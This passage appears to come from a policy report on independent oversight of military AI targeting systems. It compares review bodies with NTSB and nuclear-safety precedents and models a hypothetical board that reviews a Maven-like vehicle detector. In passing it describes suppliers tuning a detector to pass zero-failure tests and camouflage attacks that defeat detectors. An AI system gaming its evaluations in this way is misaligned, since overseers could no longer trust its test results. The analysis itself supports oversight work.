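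The ruling leaves Congress little hope of protecting a new AI board from a president who dislikes its findings. Supporters of the president's power argue that voters can hold him responsible for the executive branch only if he controls it. That argument is stronger for a body that issues orders than for one that only writes reports. But the president is also commander in chief, so he could dismiss the people reviewing his own forces. Congress could avoid this by giving the work to GAO, whose head the president cannot fire on his own. GAO can audit and publish, but because it works for Congress, it cannot regulate the executive branch.

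### An accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot write rules or punish anyone. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974, so that it could criticize the department that regulated the industry.

At about 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (NTSB, 2026). All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because its ADS-B Out transmitter was off, according to a summary by Ground News. Most civilian aircraft in busy airspace must use one, but federal rules allow military aircraft to switch it off on sensitive missions. Controllers could still see the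 helicopter on radar.

Neither aircraft had ADS-B In, which receives signals from nearby aircraft and can warn a crew about them. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

The investigators blamed both the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian regulator. In the part of the probable cause that KEYT quotes, they cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, for failing to review the route regularly, and for its "failure to act on recommendations" about the risk of a midair collision. Gaps in the Army's pilot training also contributed. The Army alone would have had less authority to examine the FAA's decisions, and the FAA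 would have had to judge its own conduct if it had run the inquiry.

The NTSB, an outside investigator, also gave the public an account before the Army did. It published its 378-page report in February 2026, about a year after the crash. The Army released its own investigation in October, twenty months after the crash. The Army's investigation described "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

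Getting anyone to act on the NTSB's findings was harder. AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* counts 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army. In September the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 unacceptable, partly because the FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In. Congress could have required it, but the House and Senate had passed competing measures. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the NTSB asked them in July to agree on one. They were still negotiating in October. Federal News Network's *Establishing a cyber safety review board* describes the NTSB's recommendations as "generally treated as gospel", which overstates their influence in this case.

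The NTSB led this investigation because an airliner was involved. When only military aircraft collide, the armed forces investigate themselves. An investigator for military AI would therefore need its own legal authority and a clear rule for when it must investigate. Congress might require an investigation whenever software helped choose a target and US forces hit a protected site or their own troops. The bombing of the girls' school in Iran would then have qualified for an initial inquiry, if only to establish whether software was involved.

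Investigators would also need a lasting record of what a targeting program did, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Without one, there might be no evidence if the military overwrites the program's logs or the supplier replaces the model. The record-keeping rule in the Senate's draft defense bill would help investigators only if the records reached someone outside the unit that fired.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board that borrows from the NTSB. The federal government had already set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021 to study major hacking incidents. The Secretary of Homeland Security appointed its members, who came from the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the National Security Agency, the FBI and private companies.

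The cyber board produced useful work quickly. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email, and called the company's security culture inadequate. But it had no power to subpoena documents, and its members included officials and executives from organizations that an incident might embarrass. Karen Evans, a former White House technology official, told Federal News Network in 2021 that the idea would require action by Congress. Congress never passed a law to protect the board, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

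An investigator's main limitation is that it starts work only after harm has occurred. Its findings can prevent a second accident, but if a system's failures are rare and catastrophic, there may be no accident to learn from before the catastrophe. Studying near misses could partly make up for this, provided that units had to report them.

### A regulator with binding power

DOE's plants have had outside regulators for some hazards since the 1980s. Environmental groups sued over pollution at Y-12, and in 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled that the national hazardous waste law applied to the plant. From then on, an outside agency could regulate the plant's solvents and other chemical waste, but DOE continued to judge the safety of its uranium because the law excludes nuclear materials.

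The ruling gave regulators authority but not all the penalties they needed. In April 1992, in a case about Fernald, the Supreme Court decided that Ohio could not fine DOE for past violations because Congress had not clearly agreed to let states punish the federal government. Within six months, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal sites for breaking the hazardous waste law. The act also required DOE to write plans for treating waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and to submit them to regulators for approval.

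Unlike the AI rules, the waste law has no blanket military exemption. The president may exempt a federal site for up to a year if the country's paramount interest requires it, and must report each exemption to Congress. The president therefore has to decide that a particular site needs the exemption, and decide again the next year to renew it. A similar clause for AI could answer the objection that a regulator would have a veto in wartime.

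In the 1990s several officials wanted to extend outside regulation to nuclear safety. Representative George Miller of California introduced a bill in February 1994 that would have required DOE to get NRC licenses for its new weapons and research facilities, but it failed. In 1995 Secretary Hazel O'Leary appointed a committee under John Ahearne, who had led the earlier advisory committee on the plants. The committee advised that outside agencies should regulate almost every aspect of safety at DOE, and it traced many of the department's problems to an "inherent conflict of interest between mission and self-regulation". But it could not decide whether the regulator should be the NRC or an enlarged Safety Board.

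In December 1996, O'Leary chose the NRC to take over regulation within ten years. Her successor, Federico Peña, first wanted a two-year trial in which the NRC would simulate regulation at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, and then at selected facilities at Oak Ridge and Savannah River. GAO objected in 1998 that the chosen sites included no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated buildings. The trial therefore could not show whether the NRC could regulate the places that had caused the concern. Similarly, a trial of outside regulation for military AI that covered only office software could not show whether a regulator could handle the systems that cause concern.

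The Safety Board opposed the change. Its chairman, John Conway, cited estimates that the NRC would need 1,100 to 1,600 more people and $150 million to $200 million a year, roughly nine to twelve times the board's budget. He also argued that DOE already regulated its contractors and could shut down their work, so the NRC's staff would be government employees checking other government employees. DiNunno, who sat on Ahearne's committee and dissented from its report, said stabilizing waste and dismantling warheads were technical problems, which lawsuits would only slow down.

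NRC regulation would have cost a significant amount, but not obviously too much. Cleaning up Fernald alone cost about $4.5 billion, enough to pay for more than twenty years of NRC regulation at the higher estimate. Nobody can say how much of the damage at Fernald a regulator would have prevented. Representative Daniel Schaefer of Colorado, who chaired a House energy subcommittee, thought regulation could have avoided many of the massive environmental problems.

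Conway's point about contractors was weaker, because DOE also set the production goals those contractors had to meet. DiNunno's defense of the existing system partly supported his opponents. He said DOE was no longer free to pollute as it once had, because outside agencies now regulated its toxic chemicals and much of its waste. If that regulation had worked, it was a reason to try outside regulation of plutonium as well.

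The Senate Armed Services Committee sided with the board. The committee feared that lawyers and judges would burden weapons work, and it saw no compelling evidence that regulation would help. A House bill in March 2000 that would have abolished the Safety Board and given its staff to the NRC also failed, and supporters of outside regulation then gave up. The committee, which had the most influence over defense programs, was the main obstacle throughout. It would also have to consider a regulator for military AI.

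The proposals for military AI are more modest. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), the Center for American Progress asks Congress to add safeguards to the 2027 defense authorization act. A statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own directives do. But unless the law also names an outside enforcer, Pentagon officials will decide whether the Pentagon has complied.

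A full regulator would inspect systems under its own legal authority, see classified tests, and refuse or withdraw permission to use a system. It would be expensive, and hard to staff because it would compete with AI companies for the same engineers. It could also become too close to the few suppliers it worked with. During a war it might approve almost anything, because its leaders would not want to be blamed for delaying a defense. The president's new power to dismiss commissioners makes that more likely.

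State governments are an exception. New Mexico could threaten DOE's waste repository in December 2026 because the president does not appoint the state's environment secretary. But a state can regulate a federal activity only where Congress allows it, and there is little reason to expect Congress to do so for weapons. A regulator for military AI would therefore almost certainly be a federal agency.

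### Civilian evaluators with clearances

Outside experts can also work inside the organization that builds or uses an AI system. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

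OpenAI made similar agreements a month later with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Under these terms, evaluators, unlike a visiting inspector, can examine a model before its release, talk to the people who trained it and rerun an experiment the same day. That is fast enough to be useful when the Pentagon wants a new model in use within 30 days. A board that first learned of the model at its release would barely have started reading the documents by then.

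METR's staff have less authority than bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot send away. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and its power comes mostly from what it can publish. If METR found that a model was unsafe for a military use, it could not stop the company from delivering the model or the Pentagon from using it.

Evaluators at a developer would also see only part of a military system. They may know that altered images easily mislead a model, but not that a unit on a classified network relies on it to mark targets, or that an officer has ten seconds to check each one. If the Pentagon changed suppliers, as it did after breaking with Anthropic, the evaluators would remain with the old supplier.

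Placing cleared civilians inside the Pentagon would solve that problem. They could watch officers use a targeting program, read its logs and compare its results in combat with those in tests. However, the government grants clearances and can withdraw them, and classification could remove far more from a report than Anthropic's narrow redactions. The evaluators would be better protected if a law gave them a fixed term and the right to send their full findings to the congressional defense committees.

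Both programs began in the autumn of 2026, so their record is too short to judge. Independent review can fail, as it did when the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case also missed the fault. Outsiders who share an office with a project team may adopt its assumptions, and an organization that depends on continued access has a reason to phrase its criticism gently. The pool of experts is also small. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect reviews of two of the military's potential suppliers.

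### The five forms compared

The table compares how the forms would probably work for military AI under the law in late 2026. The entries on access and publication assume that Congress gives each reviewer staff with security clearances, since a reviewer without them could do little with a classified system.

| Form | Independence | Access to secrets | Force | Speed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
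| Advisory board | Outside the Pentagon, but the president fills its seats | Broad by law, weak if officials stop cooperating | The Secretary must answer but may refuse | Months for a formal answer, days for a staff letter | Public unless classified |
| Rights board | Outside the Pentagon, but the president can probably fire members | Classified files, with company records only through the attorney general | Advice only | Often years for a major report | Public after agencies declassify it |
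| Accident investigator | High if a law creates it, very low under an executive order | Strong after an accident, if logs survive | Advice, backed by public attention | About a year, and only after harm | A full report, with classified parts removed |
| Regulator | Outside the Pentagon, but the president can probably fire its leaders | Its own right to inspect | Permits, orders and fines | Slow to approve, fast to stop a system | Rules in public, many decisions in secret |
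| Cleared evaluators | Depends on the company or department that admits them | Deepest, but only where they sit | None beyond their findings | Days or weeks, before deployment | Subject to redaction and delay |

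## A nuclear-style review applied to a targeting system

The case in this section is invented. Congress has created an advisory board for military AI, modeled on the Safety Board, with engineers who hold security clearances. The Army uses a program that watches drone video and marks military vehicles, and an officer checks each mark before passing the vehicle on as a possible target. Units rely on the program about 10,000 times a month, and its supplier updates it monthly. The board has to advise the Secretary of Defense on whether the program is safe enough.

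The nearest real system is Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven's models put a yellow box around a potential target in live video for human analysts to review.

### What a clean test establishes

The supplier reports that the program made no dangerous errors on 3,000 independent test images, meaning it never marked a civilian vehicle, such as a bus or a tractor, as military. Using the rule of three, the same arithmetic as for safety integrity levels, the board can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 uses a month, the program could have passed this test and still make an average of up to ten dangerous errors a month.

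The true figure may be much lower, even zero, but a test of 3,000 images cannot establish that. To lower the upper bound to one error a month, the program would need to test 30,000 images without a dangerous error. A single dangerous error in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 16 a month.

These figures also depend on how the supplier chose the images. Suppose they are frames from 100 drone flights, 30 from each. Frames from one flight show much the same road in the same light, so the program may get all 30 right or all 30 wrong. In the worst case the supplier has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 300 errors a month. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much confidence engineers can have when test results may depend on one another.

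Or suppose only 600 of the images contain civilian vehicles. The program could not have made a dangerous error on the other 2,400. The bound is then 1 in 200 for scenes with civilian traffic, so a unit watching busy roads could see up to 50 errors a month.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that a supplier can also tune a program to pass the test. The easiest way is to make it mark fewer objects, which reduces false alarms but leaves more enemy tanks unmarked. The board would have to count missed tanks as well as false alarms, and test the program on images the supplier has never seen.

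The officer's check should catch some of the errors. If officers caught nine in ten, the upper bound would fall from ten errors a month to one. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes an officer who described approving the system's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The board could measure what share of errors officers catch by planting false marks during exercises.

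The board would also have to compare the program with people. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers had trouble doing this because they had no baseline for human performance. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Those figures don't measure how often each mistakes a bus for a tank. The board would need to give trained analysts the same images as Maven and the same few seconds to decide.

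### Why the battlefield differs from the test

The rule of three applies only if the images in use resemble those in the test. From its first deployment, Maven had trouble with images unlike those it was trained on. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the developers trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, but first used it in a place with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time at first, and about 80% after a little over a week of software updates.

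Later moves to new environments were harder. Manson said algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they could not recognize objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30% until suppliers retrained the algorithms on new images, which took time.

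Controlled tests support this. Detectors often get worse when conditions differ from their training, so Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at the Defense Department and West Point, built simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather for *Multiple Distribution Shift*. *SULAND v2* (2026) studied landmine detection from drones and ground robots and found that the ranking of the programs changed in unfamiliar conditions. An honest test could therefore lead the Army to choose the wrong supplier. Larger models did not consistently solve the problem.

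An enemy will also try to create conditions that the test left out. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a small experiment in which camouflage cut a vehicle detector's score from 99.5% to 38.2%. Testers may struggle to find enough realistic examples. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) found camouflaged pictures for only seven of its 15 types of military vehicle. For the most advanced camouflage it had 69 images, mostly taken close up from the ground. Even if a detector scored perfectly on all 69, its true failure rate could be as high as about 4%.

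A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and a third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had found a real vehicle, so an image test would probably have counted the detection as a success. The board would therefore have to follow a sample of marks through to the decision to strike.

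### Why an update can void the result

Retraining changes the program that the board tested. Engineers call an error a "negative flip" when the old version got an image right and the new one gets it wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test images on which this happens.

Suppose the March version makes 40 mistakes on 10,000 images and the April version makes only 25, but 15 of those 25 are on images that the March version got right. The negative flip rate is then 0.15%. Officers who have learned the old version's weaknesses will not expect the new ones. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), such flips are most likely when developers add new categories, and they can occur even where the program is highly confident. An update that teaches the program to recognize a new rocket launcher might therefore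 make it start marking some civilian trucks as targets.

The board could run each new version on the old images within hours and list every result that changed. That would catch many faults, but a supplier that knows the images can train the program to pass. Fresh images avoid this problem, but over many versions, one becomes more likely to pass by chance. If 17 successive versions each had a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 new images. The chance that at least one would pass is about 58%.

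### The nuclear clock

Under the U.S. Code, the main steps of a Safety Board recommendation can take 30, 45, 90 and 365 days, a total of 530. With monthly updates, the supplier would release about 17 new versions in that time. The two 45-day extensions the law allows would raise that to 620 days and about 20 versions. Wartime updates can come much faster. In 2017, Maven's developers refined their algorithm six times in about eight days. At that pace, they would produce roughly 400 versions in 530 days.

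Suppose that in December officers begin rejecting the program's marks over snowy roads three times as often as before. The board's engineers run the current version on 600 snowy images of civilian vehicles, and it marks four of them as military, or 1 in 150. If 2,000 of the month's uses are over similar roads, the Army can expect about 13 dangerous errors a month before the officers' checks. On December 15, the board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation that the Army stop using the program over snow until the supplier fixes it. Under the nuclear timetable, the Secretary must answer by February 28, when much of the winter is over.

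### Deadlines and triggers

A procedure for software should finish within one update cycle. This table gives one possible timetable.

| Step | Nuclear procedure | Possible AI procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Department comments on the draft | 30 days | 2 days |
| Secretary answers | 45 days | 5 days |
| Department writes a plan | 90 days | 3 days |
| Department finishes the work | 365 days | 20 days |
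| Total | 530 days | 30 days |

Twenty days may not be enough to retrain a program, since the Army might first have to collect thousands of new images. The department could meet the deadline with a temporary restriction, such as having a second analyst check every mark over snow. It could lift the restriction once a repaired version passes.

The Pentagon would object that senior officials fighting a war cannot answer a technical report in five days. The Secretary could delegate the answer to a named deputy supported by a few on-call engineers, whose salaries would be the main cost. A more serious drawback is that both sides would be more likely to make mistakes in a hurry. The board might misread the logs, or the department might refuse the board's advice because it had no time to consider it. Short deadlines therefore suit restrictions that a commander can easily reverse, and the board should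 allow more time for advice on redesigning a system. If the department missed a deadline, the law could treat its silence as a refusal and require the board to notify Congress that day.

The board could not review every use at this speed, so it would need rules for when to start a review. Triggers could include the same strikes that would prompt an accident investigation, on protected sites or friendly troops, as well as a unit's move to a new region or season, or a sharp rise in officers' rejections. Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work Khlaaf and Myers West draw on, described a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that grave civilian harm should also trigger a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting.

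An automatic pause would give an enemy a reason to invent civilian deaths, because each false report could switch off an American system. A trigger that only starts a review would reduce that risk, though false reports would still waste the staff's time. Even without false reports, the workload could be heavy. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If 1% of those strikes had set off a review, the board would have had about 135 cases, so it would need to sort them within a day or two and investigate only a few in depth. If a command did not report an incident, the board could open a case based on press reports, soldiers' complaints or its own reading of the logs.

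### Logs and updates

The board would have missed the problem with snow if it had waited for an annual report. It needs continuous access to a log of each mark, the program version, the officer's decision and how long that decision took. Software can then detect changes in the images or in the rejection rate. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that engineers should judge such monitors by their decision time as well as their accuracy. Speed matters here because a unit that uses the system 1,000 times a day would reach 10,000 uses in ten days.

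Commanders have good reasons to be wary of the log. It would show where American drones are looking, so anyone who stole it would learn a great deal about current operations. Officers might also hesitate if they thought an outsider would judge every click. To reduce these risks, the board's staff could read the log inside a Pentagon facility, with exact locations hidden and names replaced by codes, and could wait a few days for records of an operation still under way. Storing video would cost more than storing decisions, so the Army might keep every decision, all video connected to a strike, and a sample of the other video. If the Pentagon refused access, the board could subpoena the supplier's records, provided Congress gave it that power. It could also tell Congress which versions of the system were in use without an outside check.

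The board should also review how the supplier makes updates, because it cannot study each version in depth. It would examine where new images come from, who labels them, which tests every version must pass and how quickly a unit can return to the previous version. It should pay particular attention to labeling. Manson said that Maven's developers first used volunteers from the military services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. By 2026 one agency had a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

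The strongest military objection is that reviewing updates could keep a worse program in use. In Ukraine, delaying the retrained algorithms by a month would have left soldiers with software that missed most of the tanks. The board could address this by letting an update go ahead at once if it passed a standing set of tests, then checking it on fresh images afterward. An update that failed would need a senior officer's signature. The extra work would be modest. If two analysts each spent a minute on every image, labeling 3,000 new images a month would take 100 hours, though collecting them could require extra flights.

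A supplier might refuse to reveal how it trains its models. The board could then recommend that the Army not renew the contract, or report that it had tested the program but could not vouch for the next version.

### Secret findings and empty seats

An enemy could learn from a full report on the snow problem when the program works badly, so the board would have to keep the report classified. The board could still publish a short summary that leaves out the snow but states that it reviewed a vehicle-detection program, that the error rate was above the department's limit, and whether the Secretary accepted its advice. After NPR investigated the 2019 strike in Syria, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. If a rule had required a summary, the survivor would at least have learned that the review was over and whether it had changed the first conclusion.

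Military officials would object that an enemy can piece together secrets from several harmless summaries, or use the summaries as propaganda. Delaying publication by a few months would reduce the first risk but not the second. Writing two versions would also take staff time, and officials could stall the public version by reviewing it slowly for secrets. To prevent this, the law could give the department 30 days to object to particular sentences and let the board publish the rest. If the department objected to the whole summary, the board could publish the date of its report, disclose that the department had blocked the summary, and send the full text to the defense committees.

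The board would also need rules for empty seats. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, notes that the Safety Board planned to continue its essential evaluations without a quorum, but it lost the power to demand a formal answer. For the AI board, Congress could let members stay until their successors arrived and let the remaining members, however few, use all the board's powers. If no members remained, the staff could send their findings to GAO, which could publish them and report to Congress.

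One drawback of these rules is that a member who had quarreled with everyone else could stay for years. Another is that one person could demand an answer from the Secretary of Defense in the middle of a war. Officials would reasonably call that too much influence for someone nobody elected. Congress could limit that influence by requiring the board's chief engineer to certify the evidence behind any recommendation from a single member. The board could not make a president nominate anyone, but these rules would make leaving seats empty a less effective way to silence it.

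### If the Secretary rejects the advice

Suppose the Secretary refuses to stop using the program on snow-covered ground. Enemy columns are moving through the mountains, and without the program, officers would miss tanks that threaten American troops. The Secretary may be right, because the board knows the program's error rate but not the whole military situation.

The board could propose a narrower measure, such as a second check of each mark near a village. If the Secretary refused that too, the law could require written reasons within two days, along with an estimate of the errors the department would accept. The defense committees would receive both. If the danger were severe, the board could go to the president, as the nuclear law allows, but the president would have perhaps three days to decide.

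The Army could keep using the program throughout. The board would continue to read the logs and could reopen the case if errors rose. If American forces hit a bus on a snowy road in January, investigators would have the board's warning, the Secretary's reasons for rejecting it, and a record of how long the officer had looked at the mark.
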